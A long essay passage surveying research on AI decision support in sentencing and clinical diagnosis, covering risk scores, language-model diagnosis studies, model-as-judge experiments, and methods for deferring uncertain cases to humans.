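### What the law asks of the human

Eric Loomis argued before the Wisconsin Supreme Court that a judge had violated his right to due process by using a COMPAS risk score at sentencing. The score compared him with a group instead of judging him individually, he said, and the company that made it would not disclose how it weighed the factors. In *State v. Loomis* (2016) the court rejected his claim but limited how judges may use the score. As *Artificial Administration in Action* explains, they must take account of four cautions:

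- the method is a trade secret;
- nobody had yet validated the score on Wisconsin's population;
- some studies had raised the question of whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk;
- its makers must keep monitoring and updating it as populations change.

The score also may not be the "determinative factor" in a sentence, and the judge must explain which other factors independently support it.

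This requires the judge to have her own reasons, but they need not include anything the score left out. A judge could write that a long criminal record independently supports a long sentence, even though the record had already raised the score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, in a separate opinion, wanted judges to go further and evaluate on the record the tool's strengths and weaknesses and its relevance to the individual sentence. A judge who did that properly would at least have to consider what the score had already counted.

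The European Union's AI Act puts more of the burden on those who build and buy the system. It classes AI as high-risk if a court uses it to help interpret facts or law, or to apply the law to a case. The maker must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. A court that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

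These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. They will now apply to high-risk systems used in courts from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

The judges in Angelova's study could override the algorithm, had been trained in how it worked, and received a report listing facts it did not use. Most of them still did worse than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling judges which of the people they released later committed misconduct, along with the facts about those people that the algorithm had not used.

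## Can language models use what forms could not hold?

The judges in Angelova's study read a pretrial report that included the officer's concerns. Those concerns helped to predict misconduct, but the algorithm had no field for them. A large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to interpret and produce language, could read that report, a nurse's note, a hearing transcript or a judge's written reasons without anyone having to decide in advance which facts need a field.

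Language models that read free text help most with facts that are too rare or take too much work to put on a form. A doctor who writes "on warfarin since last year's clot, missed two doses" has recorded three facts, and a tick-box for blood thinners would keep only the first. Free text can also state that a patient is not on blood thinners, whereas a blank field might only mean that nobody recorded the answer. Much of the information missing from forms is already elsewhere in the record, as Kariotis and colleagues found with uncoded mental health diagnoses.

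But a model that reads notes can still use only what someone noticed and wrote down. Suppose 100 patients with gut bleeding take warfarin. Doctors ask 70 of them about it and write down the answer for 60. A score with no field for warfarin misses all 100, while a model that reads the notes perfectly finds 60. In the notes, the other 40 look just like patients who don't take the drug.

Two doctors who mean different things by "liver disease" on a form will also mean different things by it in a free-text note. A model can at least look for further detail, such as a scan result, and apply one definition to every patient.

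### Seventy-six emergency patients

The best-known test of a language model on real notes is *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in April. It used the records of 76 patients from the emergency department of a Boston teaching hospital. OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced physicians were given the same text, and each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three stages: on the patient's arrival, after an emergency doctor's evaluation, and on admission to a ward or intensive care.

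Two other physicians had read each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, to settle the final diagnosis. They then graded each list from 0 to 5 without knowing who or what had written it. The table gives the share of lists that scored 4 or 5, meaning they contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
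| Arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model led the first physician by nine patients at the first stage and two at the last. Brodeur and colleagues found statistically significant differences only at the first two stages. Grading the lists took some judgement, since the two graders initially gave the same score to only 54% of them.

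Both sides had the same facts, as Meehl required, so the study compares how well they combined them. Meehl made an exception to his finding for open-ended questions, and a diagnosis with no list of answers to choose from is about as open-ended as a medical question gets. This evidence weakens that exception. The study can't show whether the notes contained everything that mattered, because the two physicians never saw the patients and had no information about them beyond the notes.

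### Who wrote the notes

Kristen Panthagani, who is training in emergency medicine, objects in You Can Know Things' *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* that the emergency team, not the model, interviewed and examined the patients, decided which tests to order and wrote up the results.

The text also included the team's own conclusions. An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), lists what the model received. On arrival, this included the patient's age, main complaint, vital signs, a nurse's note and a presumptive diagnosis. The second stage added the emergency doctor's reasoning, and the third added the admitting team's assessment and plan. A reader could therefore score well by repeating what the notes suggested. The two physicians had the same help, so this doesn't explain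 the model's lead. But the published results don't include a score for the notes' own diagnoses, so we can't tell how much the model or the physicians added to them.

Panthagani also points out that the two physicians were specialists in internal medicine. Emergency doctors have far more practice at making lists from the little that is known on arrival. The pattern in the table fits her objection, because the internists came closest to the model at admission, the stage they deal with in their own work. It also fits a simpler explanation, that everyone's answers converge as the notes become more complete, and only a comparison with emergency doctors would show which explanation is right.

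Her third objection is that grading lists of diagnoses against the final diagnosis gives doctors no credit for prioritising dangerous possibilities. An emergency doctor who sees a patient with chest pain wants above all to know whether it could kill him, so the doctor's list will favour a heart attack over heartburn even if heartburn is likelier. Brodeur and colleagues did measure this priority in a separate set of simulated cases. The model's lists typically included 92% of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, which was not significantly better than physicians' lists.

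The average may also hide failures among particular patients. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield notes in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the paper doesn't analyse whether errors concentrate among, for example, elderly patients or people who don't speak English. This matters more for a model that depends on notes than for a doctor in the room, who can call an interpreter. A patient who struggles to describe her symptoms will probably have less detailed notes. All 76 patients were also ill enough to be admitted, so the study doesn't test decisions about whom to send home, which the Glasgow-Blatchford Score addresses.

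The paper concedes much of this. It calls the emergency experiment a proof of concept, notes that emergency decisions often centre on immediate management rather than diagnosis, and acknowledges that clinicians also use what they see and hear, such as a patient's level of distress. Adam Rodman, one of its senior authors, nonetheless defends its main claim in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), stressing that the model worked with the messy data of a real emergency department. He is right that nobody tidied these records for the study in the way that writers tidy teaching cases. But even a messy note contains only what a clinician chose to record.

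Rodman accepts this too. *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026) quotes him as saying that models are very good at integrating information "that a physician curates from other sources". When he examines patients himself, he can "hear the hesitation in their voices", look at them and call other people who know something. He sees the model as a second set of eyes that might warn a doctor going in the wrong direction.

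A hospital could find out how much such notes leave out by asking the treating doctors for their own estimates and testing whether these improve on the model's, as Alur and colleagues did with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score. Pairing identical patients would be almost impossible with free text, but grouping patients whom no model can distinguish could still work.

### Keeping several diagnoses open

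A doctor's first list of possible diagnoses, called a differential diagnosis, also determines what later notes contain. If she suspects a patient's chest pain comes from a torn artery, she orders a scan, and the radiologist's report becomes part of the record. If nobody considers a torn artery, the record will contain no such report for a model to read.

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) found that models did worst at this early step, listing the possible diagnoses. Their study in *JAMA Network Open*, *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, took 21 models through 29 written cases from a medical manual in stages, from this first list to tests, final diagnosis and treatment. In many instances, the models failed more than 80% of the questions about the first list. Once they had all the information about a case, they reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of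 the time, according to Mass General Brigham's *ai chatbot lacks clinical reasoning*.

The 80% failure rate partly reflects strict marking. To pass a question, a model had to include every correct answer and no incorrect one. Suppose a question offers ten diagnoses and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it gets all ten right only 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, of the time, so it fails about 80% of such questions. It would fail only 15% of questions that offered a single diagnosis. Average accuracy over all the questions was between 81% and 90%. After adjustment for other factors, accuracy was still about 21 percentage points lower for first lists than for final diagnoses, so strict marking does not fully explain the failure rate.

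The results of Rao and colleagues don't establish either part of their conclusion that models settle on one answer too early, whereas clinicians hold on to their uncertainty and refine it. A model can fail one of these questions by listing too many diagnoses or too few, and no clinicians took the test. The researchers also left the models' optional reasoning settings off, so the models may be able to do better.

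Both studies tested the model o1, and its results look much better in the *Science* study in large part because of how answers were marked. The *Science* study passed any list that contained the right diagnosis, whereas the *JAMA Network Open* study would fail a list of five that contained the right diagnosis and one poor suggestion. Ignoring poor suggestions can inflate the score of a model that produces long lists. The blogger allenlimd observes in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the model's advantage in the *Science* paper was largest on a set of treatment questions that awarded points for each item mentioned. It scored 89% on those questions, against 34% for physicians with their usual reference sources. This is less of a concern for the emergency cases, where lists were limited to five entries.

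Newer models have not clearly closed the gap between knowing medicine and working through a case. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* describes an examination on prenatal diagnosis in which ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered every matching question correctly. On questions that required combining a patient's history with her test results, the best model scored up to 25 percentage points below the chief physician. This was a single examination with one senior doctor, so the size of the gap may differ in other fields.

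### A war crimes appeal

A language model can read a court file as easily as a medical one. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it. Comparing decisions across the versions shows how much each factor mattered.

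Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy for the defendant did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment behaved like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran reworded their instructions to make the model decide more like the judges, but this did not work. The size of the judges' response is uncertain because there were only 31 judges, about eight for each of the four versions. Posner has since described sympathy as influencing them "at the margins".

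He did so in a lecture in April 2026, which the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarises. The lecture also covered a second experiment, in which human judges and models decided which jurisdiction's law should apply to a dispute. The models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes, while the judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

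These results can be read as showing that the judges erred and the model followed the law more closely. That is plainly right in the second experiment where a judge misstated a fact or a rule, and it is a natural reading of the first. If a defendant's likeable character has no bearing on the legal question, a judge who responds to it is doing what Bagaric complains of when he cites research on offenders' looks and social standing.

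On the other reading, the judges knew something about judging that the model lacked. The students' decisions closely matched the model's, and Posner and Saran point out that most people would not consider those students qualified to be judges. Experience may teach judges to recognize when a rule produces a result that the law should avoid. A Washington Post column, excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggests that the judges' fallibility and their wisdom may be the same thing.

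The experiment cannot show which reading is right. The researchers built the precedent into the case, so they can measure whether a decision follows it, but no recorded outcome shows whether sympathy should have counted. The students' decisions are weak evidence for the second reading, because students may lack other skills that judges need and still be right about this appeal. The result also wouldn't transfer directly to sentencing, where the law often requires judges to consider an offender's circumstances and a model that ignored them would be making a legal error.

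The sympathetic details were in the text given to GPT-4o but did not affect its output, so missing information doesn't explain the difference. Replacing a form with free text lets a model receive facts the form would have left out, but those facts may still have no effect on the result.

### What written judgments leave out

Posner's explanation is that models learn the "official story" of the law, the formal reasoning in published opinions, and not what actually influenced the judges. If a judge upholds an appeal partly because she pities the defendant, she will probably write only about precedent. A model trained on thousands of such opinions would learn that precedent decides cases. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training a model on judges' private reasons. GPT-4o also learned from a great deal of text unrelated to courts.

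The same difficulty affects sentencing. A language model could read judges' reasons, which tables of past sentences leave out, and could learn that a factor such as drunkenness counts differently in different cases, as Chiao wants. But under instinctive synthesis judges don't state how much weight they gave each factor, so the model would have to infer the weights from the sentences imposed, just as Goldberg derived the weights in his equations from his psychologists' judgements.

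Asking the model to explain its decision may not help. Posner warns that a model's explanation may not match what produced the decision, and the same is true of some judges' explanations.

Models that act as judges in experiments also start from facts that someone else has settled. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), the model playing the judge receives the facts of the case, a summary of the legal issue and arguments written by another model, so it never has to decide which of two witnesses is telling the truth. A transcript of their testimony would give it more information, including contradictions that a tired judge might overlook, but would omit how each witness behaved while answering.

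Some judges have used language models for a smaller task, working out what words mean. One American appeals judge asked a model whether installing a trampoline in the ground counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He found the answer helpful, though the case was decided on other grounds. Because these models learn from the writing of huge numbers of people, their answers may be reasonable evidence of ordinary usage. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, criticise the further claim that using models this way makes judging more objective. Coan and Surden (2025) connect the apparent neutrality of such answers with the hope, which goes back at least to Jeremy Bentham, that clearer law could keep judges' own views out of their decisions.

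Hart's example of a rule banning vehicles from a park shows a limit of language models. People can disagree about whether the rule covers bicycles, and better knowledge of English cannot resolve the disagreement. A model that classes a bicycle as a vehicle adopts one answer without settling the question. "Reasonable" is harder still. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) examines how closely models' judgements of what is reasonable match people's, and treats a match as an impressive achievement because the word is a standard and not a rule. If 60 of 100 people consider a three-week delay in paying reasonable, a model that correctly predicts the majority view has predicted an opinion. The judge still has to decide whether the law should follow it.

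### Listening to the patient

Recordings could preserve some of what notes and transcripts lose. In the example of the woman who is afraid of her son, he might be in the room when the doctor asks whether she has any problems at home.

| Kind of record | What it might contain |
|---|---|
| Form | "Problems at home: no" |
| Doctor's note | "No problems at home", or "hesitant when asked about home" |
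| Transcript | "No. No, we're fine." |
| Sound recording | The same words after a long pause |
| Video | The pause, and a glance at her son |

The doctor's note could be the most or least useful of these, depending on whether he noticed the hesitation. A recording would capture it either way, so it might even help with knowledge he can't put into words. Someone would still have to show that a model can tell the pauses that matter from the rest.

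Evidence of this is thin. Brodeur and colleagues cite studies suggesting that current models reason less well about sounds and images than about text. Rao and colleagues compared questions with and without images, such as X-rays and heart tracings. Several models did better on those with images, by 9 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Pro, but most showed no significant difference. The two sets of questions covered different material, so a better score may only mean that the questions with images were easier. A heart tracing is also a medical test with an established interpretation, unlike a clinician's impression of a patient from across a room.

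Many clinics already use "ambient scribes" to draft notes from consultations. Brodeur and colleagues hope that these will supply recordings for research on what models can learn from a whole encounter. At present, though, scribes usually produce another note, and the software selects what goes into it. The notes in *Ambient scribe in general practice* contained more of the signs doctors observed, even though a scribe would be expected to miss whatever the doctor sees but doesn't mention. Perhaps doctors had started describing their findings aloud so that the software would record them.

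Automatic notes could also remove a signal that models now use. What a doctor chooses to write down can reveal concern, much as ordering a blood test at 4 a.m. can. If she types "looks unwell" at the end of a busy shift, she probably thinks it matters. An automatic scribe that records every remark would make the phrase harder to distinguish from routine details, and one that summarises might drop it. Keeping the recordings would let researchers check what the notes left out, but patients who know the hospital is keeping them may be less open.

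## How can a model recognise a case it should not decide?

Even a language model that reads every note will be given cases it cannot handle, and its designers can let it abstain, which means giving no answer. Deferral is abstention that passes the case to a named person, such as the doctor on duty. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers. People abstain too, as Burgess's prison psychiatrists did when they left many parole cases undecided.

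### Chow's rule

Chow (1957), who studied machines that read printed characters, gave refusals a cost of their own alongside the costs of errors. The rule named after him compares the two. Suppose an error costs 1 and a deferral costs *c*, which covers the doctor's time and any delay. If the model's best answer has a probability *q* of being right, answering costs 1 − *q* on average and deferring costs *c*. The model should therefore answer only if

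1 − *q* ≤ *c*

The model answers only when its estimated chance of error is at most *c*. A hospital that sets *c* at 0.05 is willing to have a doctor review 20 cases to prevent one error.

For a yes-or-no question, the rule creates three zones. If *c* is 0.2, the model answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 80%, answers "no" when it is below 20%, and defers in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a probability of 88% leads to the same action as one of 96%, so the model only has to place each case in the right zone. If *c* is 0.5 or more, the model never defers, because the more likely answer always has at least a 50% chance of being right.

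The penalty for deferring can also vary from case to case, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). A hospital could set a higher penalty at 3 a.m., when one doctor covers several wards. Errors can also have different penalties, such as 1 for a missed bleed and 0.1 for an unnecessary admission. If a patient has a 4% risk of a bleed, the expected penalty is then 0.04 for sending her home and 0.096 for admitting her, so the model should defer only if the penalty for a doctor's review is below 0.04.

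### Trading coverage for accuracy

In an invented set of 1,000 cases, a model has a 1% chance of error on 400 cases, 5% on 300, 15% on 200 and 40% on 100. The table shows what happens as the designers raise the minimum confidence at which the model may answer.

| Confidence required | Cases answered | Expected errors | Accuracy on answered cases | Total cost if *c* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 89 | 91.1% | 89 |
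| 80% | 900 | 49 | 94.6% | 59 |
| 90% | 700 | 19 | 97.3% | 49 |
| 98% | 400 | 4 | 99.0% | 64 |

If deferring a case is a tenth as bad as deciding it wrongly (*c* = 0.1), then under Chow's rule the model decides only when it is at least 90% confident, which minimises the expected total harm from errors and deferrals. A hospital that can't quantify how bad a deferral is can start from its capacity instead. If its doctors have time for 300 of 1,000 cases, the model decides the 700 it is most confident about. Researchers call this selective prediction.

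The accuracy column leaves out the cases that the doctors decide. If the doctors are wrong about 20% of those 300 hard cases, they add 60 errors to the model's 19. The total of 79 is only ten fewer than the model would have made alone.

The trade also depends on good estimates of confidence. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), Chow's rule does not give the best balance when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and a separate threshold for each possible answer does better. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026), raising the threshold lowers accuracy if the model is more accurate on the cases this discards than on the cases it keeps. Suppose a model is right on 96% of cases when its confidence is between 90% and 95%, but on only 93% when its confidence is higher. Raising the threshold from 90% to 95% would then discard its better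 answers.

### Learning where the human is right

Chow's rule with a fixed penalty for deferring does not account for how good the human is at a particular kind of case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed learning to defer, in which the system also learns where the human is likely to be right. In their example, a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment should still answer if the doctor is even worse at detecting them.

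Suppose the model correctly classifies 70 of 100 unpigmented growths and the doctor 60, while for 100 ordinary growths the model gets 90 right and the doctor 95. With *c* at 0.2, Chow's rule defers the unpigmented growths to the doctor and leaves the ordinary ones to the model, which gives 60 + 90 = 150 correct decisions. Assigning the unpigmented growths to the model and the ordinary ones to the doctor would give 70 + 95 = 165.

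Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the objective as

L(*h*, *r*) = E[ 1{*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*} · 1{*r*(*x*) = 0} + 1{*m* ≠ *y*} · 1{*r*(*x*) = 1} ]

Here *x* stands for the recorded inputs, *y* for the truth, *h*(*x*) for the model's answer and *m* for the human's. The "rejector" *r*(*x*) is 0 if the model answers and 1 if it defers. Each 1{…} equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all cases. L is therefore the share of cases that end in an error, whoever decided them. Training searches for the *h* and *r* that make it smallest. The ideal rejector defers when

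max P(*Y* = *y* | *x*) ≤ P(*M* = *Y* | *x*)

The left side is the chance that the model's best answer is right, and the right side is the chance that the human is right about a case with the same inputs. Designers can add a penalty for using the human's time. If the human is equally reliable on every case, the right side is constant and the rule becomes Chow's.

Designers can add "defer" to the model's possible answers and train the model on cases with both the correct answer and the expert's decision. Training the model together with the rejector, the part that decides when to defer, lets a simple model concentrate on the cases that the expert handles badly.

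Mozannar and Sontag tested this on small photographs of animals and vehicles, drawing the human's answers from those that online workers had given.

| | Answered by the model | Model's accuracy on those | Accuracy of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and rejector trained together | 51.7% | 99.2% | 96.3% |
| Separate confidence estimates for model and human | 79.5% | 96.1% | 95.1% |

The simulated human was right 95.2% of the time when working alone, so training together improved accuracy by about one point but left the human nearly half the work. The simpler method hardly changed accuracy but took over four-fifths of the work, so some institutions might prefer it.

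Madras and colleagues used real records but simulated the human with a second model that received one extra fact. For health records, the fact was the patient's main condition, which cut the error rate from 21% to 16%. For defendants' records, it was whether the person later committed a violent crime, which cut the rate from 29% to 24%. They also made the simulated human unreliable by reversing 30% of its decisions about some groups, such as younger defendants. The system learned to defer to the simulated human more often on the other groups, and the best combinations beat both the model and the simulated human. The health example is realistic, since a doctor often has a diagnosis that a model lacks, but the court example is not, because the extra fact is part of the outcome the judge is trying to predict.

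Dividing the work between a model and a person can also make a system less fair. In another of Mozannar and Sontag's tests, on detecting offensive tweets, the model wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English 23 percentage points more often than other tweets, and the simulated human did so 3 points more often. When a system compared their confidence to decide which of them should judge each tweet, the gap was 45 points. Researchers therefore need to check the combined system for bias, even if they have already checked each part.

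Later work extended the method to several experts. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) argues that minimising the early training objectives may fail to find an error-free division of work, even when the chosen type of model could represent one.

### Deferral by measured uncertainty

A model can also defer when a separate measure of its uncertainty is high. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared five such measures with two learning-to-defer systems. The task was to detect glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness, in 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed the disease.

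The simplest measure of a model's uncertainty is how close its probability is to 50%. The others measure how much the answers of ten versions of a model vary on the same photograph. One of these, SWAG, draws its versions from the range of settings a network passes through late in training.

Wundram and Baumgartner scored each system on the photographs it did not defer, averaging its accuracy on diseased eyes and on healthy ones. If a system defers the right cases, this score should rise as it defers more. The scores of both learning-to-defer systems rose at first, but one began to fall at about 15% deferral and the other at about 40%. One system had learned to defer mostly diseased eyes, including those it would have classified correctly. Small changes in the penalty for deferring also caused large jumps in how often the systems deferred. Scores rose as expected for three of the uncertainty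 measures, including SWAG, but fell steadily for another.

The researchers then blurred the photographs or added random noise. The learning-to-defer systems became harder to control, and on noisy images one of them consistently deferred photographs it would have classified correctly. SWAG gave the best results. But when they tried real photographs from a type of camera not in the training data, none of the models classified them acceptably, so there was no point in testing deferral.

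This is useful evidence against relying on learned deferral when images change, but it comes from one collection and only two learning-to-defer systems. The study used a fixed penalty for deferring and no doctors' answers. It therefore compared ways of predicting the model's own mistakes, and did not test whether the system can adapt to a doctor's strengths and weaknesses, which is the main attraction of learning to defer.

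### Deferring with guidance

Showing a doctor the model's assessment of a deferred case may or may not help. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, built a language model that estimates the probability of a disorder from reports of spinal scans. It defers the cases with estimates closest to 50%, and gives its best reason for and its best reason against the disorder being present. In a pilot study, 20 biomedical researchers judged the 30 most uncertain reports. They saw these reasons only if they disagreed with the model, so the reasons could not correct a mistake that the researchers and the model had both made.

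In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) let the system choose whether to decide alone, defer to a radiologist, or defer and show the radiologist the AI's assessment. They used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had checked for 14 conditions, both with and without AI help.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
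| Radiologists with AI guidance | 92.3% |
| System choosing between AI and unguided radiologists | 92.0% |
| System choosing among all three | 97.5% |

The last system deferred 38.2% of cases. It was just as accurate when its only input was the name of the condition, without the X-ray. With that input alone, it must treat all patients alike for a given condition, so a hospital could write the system's policy as a table of 14 lines. The system had learned which conditions each reader handles best, which is useful, but it had not learned which patients are unusual.

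Different radiologists had read different X-rays, so Sun and colleagues pooled their answers into a single imaginary expert. The radiologist on duty at a hospital on a particular night may have different weaknesses from this pooled expert. On two larger collections, the three-way system reached 98.8% and 96.9%, compared with 95.0% and 95.3% for the two-way system, but the researchers had to simulate the effect of the guidance.

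*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) also supports showing advice selectively. Its algorithm advised people only when the advice was likely to help them. People responded more to this advice than to advice given every time, and their predictions became about as accurate as the algorithm's own.

### Confidence without the decisive fact

All these systems use recorded inputs to decide whether to defer, so an unrecorded fact about a particular patient can't lead them to do so. In the earlier example of 1,000 invented patients with the same score, 20 take an unrecorded drug that raises their risk of a serious bleed to 30%. The model gives everyone a 2.56% risk, which is also its estimated chance of error when it answers "no bleed". With *c* at 5%, Chow's rule allows the model to answer for all 1,000 patients, including the 20 who take the drug.

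| | Drug not recorded | Drug recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of error for the 20 | 2.56% | 30% |
| Action for the 20 | Answer | Defer |
| Estimated chance of error for the other 980 | 2.56% | 2% |
| Action for the other 980 | Answer | Answer |
| Expected errors among the model's answers | 25.6 | 19.6 |
| Total cost, with each deferral costing 0.05 | 25.6 | 20.6 |

A stricter threshold would not separate the 20 from the other patients. With *c* at 2%, the model would defer all 1,000, because each patient's figure is 2.56%, which is above the limit.

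An unrecorded factor can make a model less confident if it is common enough. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, list missing inputs among the reasons why cases that look alike can have different outcomes. If 200 of the 1,000 patients took the drug, a model trained on such patients would estimate a 7.6% chance of error. With *c* at 5%, it would defer everyone to the doctors, both the 200 patients on the drug and the 800 who don't take it.

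Running ten versions of the model would not help. Given enough records, all ten would estimate a risk close to 2.56%. Differences between their estimates can show that the training data contains too few similar cases, but here it contains plenty.

Doku draws a similar distinction between uncertainty from scarce data and uncertainty from missing context, which includes omitted facts and changes over time. When data were scarce, abstaining on low-confidence cases improved accuracy almost steadily in tests on film recommendations, online shopping and clinical triage. When film ratings changed over time, abstaining based on the number of past ratings did no better than abstaining at random. Confidence measures that accounted for disagreement between models or for how recent the data were did better but did not fully solve the problem. Because these tests of missing context concerned changing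 tastes in films, they are better evidence for the general point than for any estimate in medicine.

Learning to defer can partly solve this problem because the human may have information the model lacks. If doctors usually ask about the drug, their past decisions may show that they do well on patients with this score. But the rejector still receives the same inputs for all 1,000 patients, so it must defer all of them or none. It may also miss the doctors' advantage if it counts only right and wrong answers, because "no bleed" remains the best yes-or-no prediction even for a patient on the drug. The doctors' knowledge would show only if the system recorded their risk estimates or gave a missed bleed more weight than an unnecessary precaution.

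### Checks that do not rely on confidence

A model's confidence can't reflect facts missing from its inputs, but other safeguards can bring those facts in. The table shows how four of these safeguards apply to such facts.

| Missing fact | Declared conditions of use | Required question | Detection of unfamiliar cases | Prompt to the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient takes warfarin | Only if staff check | Yes, if the answer is correct | No | If she knows or asks |
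| The image comes from a new type of camera | Yes, if the file names the camera | Yes | Possibly | If she notices |
| The patient looks worse than his measurements suggest | No | Only if it asks about the doctor's impression | No | Yes |
| The patient has an ulcer that nobody has seen | No | No | No | No |

**Conditions of use.** A model's makers can declare which cases it is for, and software can check these conditions before calculating a score. The conditions might require an adult patient, a camera from an approved list and no blood thinners. Hendrickx and colleagues describe this as a separate filter, which works with any model and shows why a case received no score. In the glaucoma study, a list of approved cameras would have excluded the photographs that every model handled badly. But a condition can cover only what someone thought of in advance, and it fails if the software treats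 a blank entry as a "no". Each condition also leaves more patients without a score, including some for whom the model would have done well.

Software can require an answer to a question such as "Does the patient take a blood thinner?" before it shows a score. The possible answers should include "not known", which sends the case to a doctor. Suppose staff ask all 1,000 invented patients about the drug, and 18 of the 20 who take it say so. Those 18 go to a doctor and the model assesses the other 982, which reduces the expected number of bleeds among the patients it assesses from 25.6 to 20.2. If each question takes 20 seconds, asking all 1,000 patients takes about five and a half hours of staff time.

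A required question may be worthwhile for one important drug, but not for every rare fact that might matter. Such questions therefore work best for facts that are easy to state and are common or dangerous enough to justify the time. A court would also have to verify defendants' answers.

**Detection of unfamiliar cases.** A detector compares a case's inputs with those in the training data and rejects the case if the difference is too large. It can catch a faulty sensor, or a child in a system trained on adults. Most ordinary classifiers can't do this because they learn how outcomes depend on the inputs, not which inputs are common. They may therefore give very confident predictions for cases unlike any they were trained on. A detector can't identify the 20 patients on the drug, because their recorded inputs are the same as everyone else's. It could do so only if the drug also produced unusual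 results in a test that the model receives.

**A prompt for facts outside the form.** The screen can list what the model did not receive and prompt the doctor to consider whether anything else about the patient matters. Of the four, only this one lets her act on an impression she can't explain, because she doesn't have to code it. Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, tested such prompts on 664 people who predicted house prices in an American town. For each house, participants saw a model's prediction and eight facts, some of which the model did not use.

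People who received prompts while predicting were more likely to combine the model's answer with their own judgement, but their predictions were no more accurate. People with less experience of browsing houses did worse if they learned only during training that the model lacked some facts. A reminder with each house of exactly which facts were missing reduced this harm. Even without prompts, people using the model were more accurate than the model alone, so they may already have been using the facts it lacked.

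A hospital would therefore do better to name the missing facts beside each score than to warn staff generally about the model's limits. The experiment can't show how much this would help doctors, who may have to ask a patient about a missing fact. The house buyers already had the extra facts on the screen, so the experiment didn't test whether the prompts would lead people to look for new ones.

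## Do models abstain when they should, and what do people do then?

Language models usually have no separate component that decides when to defer. The simplest way to let one abstain is to give it that option, for example by adding "I don't know" to a list of answers. This protects patients only if the model selects the option when a decisive fact is missing, and the doctor who then decides alone does at least as well as she would have without AI.

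### Exam questions with a fact removed

In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) used about 2,000 multiple-choice questions, half from American medical licensing exams and half from a commercial question bank. They gave each question and its correct answer to GPT-4.1-mini, which listed the key facts, picked the one whose removal would most obscure the answer, and rewrote the question without it. Suppose a question describes a man on warfarin who is bleeding heavily, and asks which drug will reverse the effect. Without the mention of warfarin, nothing in the question points to one drug over another. The researchers then added an option to abstain.

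The researchers tested models from the Llama, Phi, Qwen and Gemma families and four from OpenAI, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Annotators reviewed a sample of 49 altered questions and judged that a clinician would decline to answer or ask for more information in 38 of them. A Qwen model abstained on only 5 of those 38 and answered the other 33. It also abstained on 2 of the remaining 11 questions, so 5 of its 7 abstentions were appropriate.

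The instructions may explain part of this. They said that exactly one option was correct and asked the models to try their best to select it. Guessing is the best policy in an exam with no penalty for errors, and these models had learned from many exam questions. Accuracy also hardly fell when the key fact was missing. The models could apparently still find the intended answer fairly often, perhaps from the remaining clues or because they had seen the question in training, neither of which would help a doctor with a real patient.

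Machcha and colleagues also measured the models' uncertainty directly with conformal prediction, a technique that turns a model's probabilities into a set of answers that should include the correct one at least 90% of the time. A larger set means the model is more uncertain. The researchers used 30% of the questions to choose a probability cut-off, then applied it to the rest. If the cut-off is 20% and a model gives four options probabilities of 55%, 25%, 15% and 5%, the set contains the first two.

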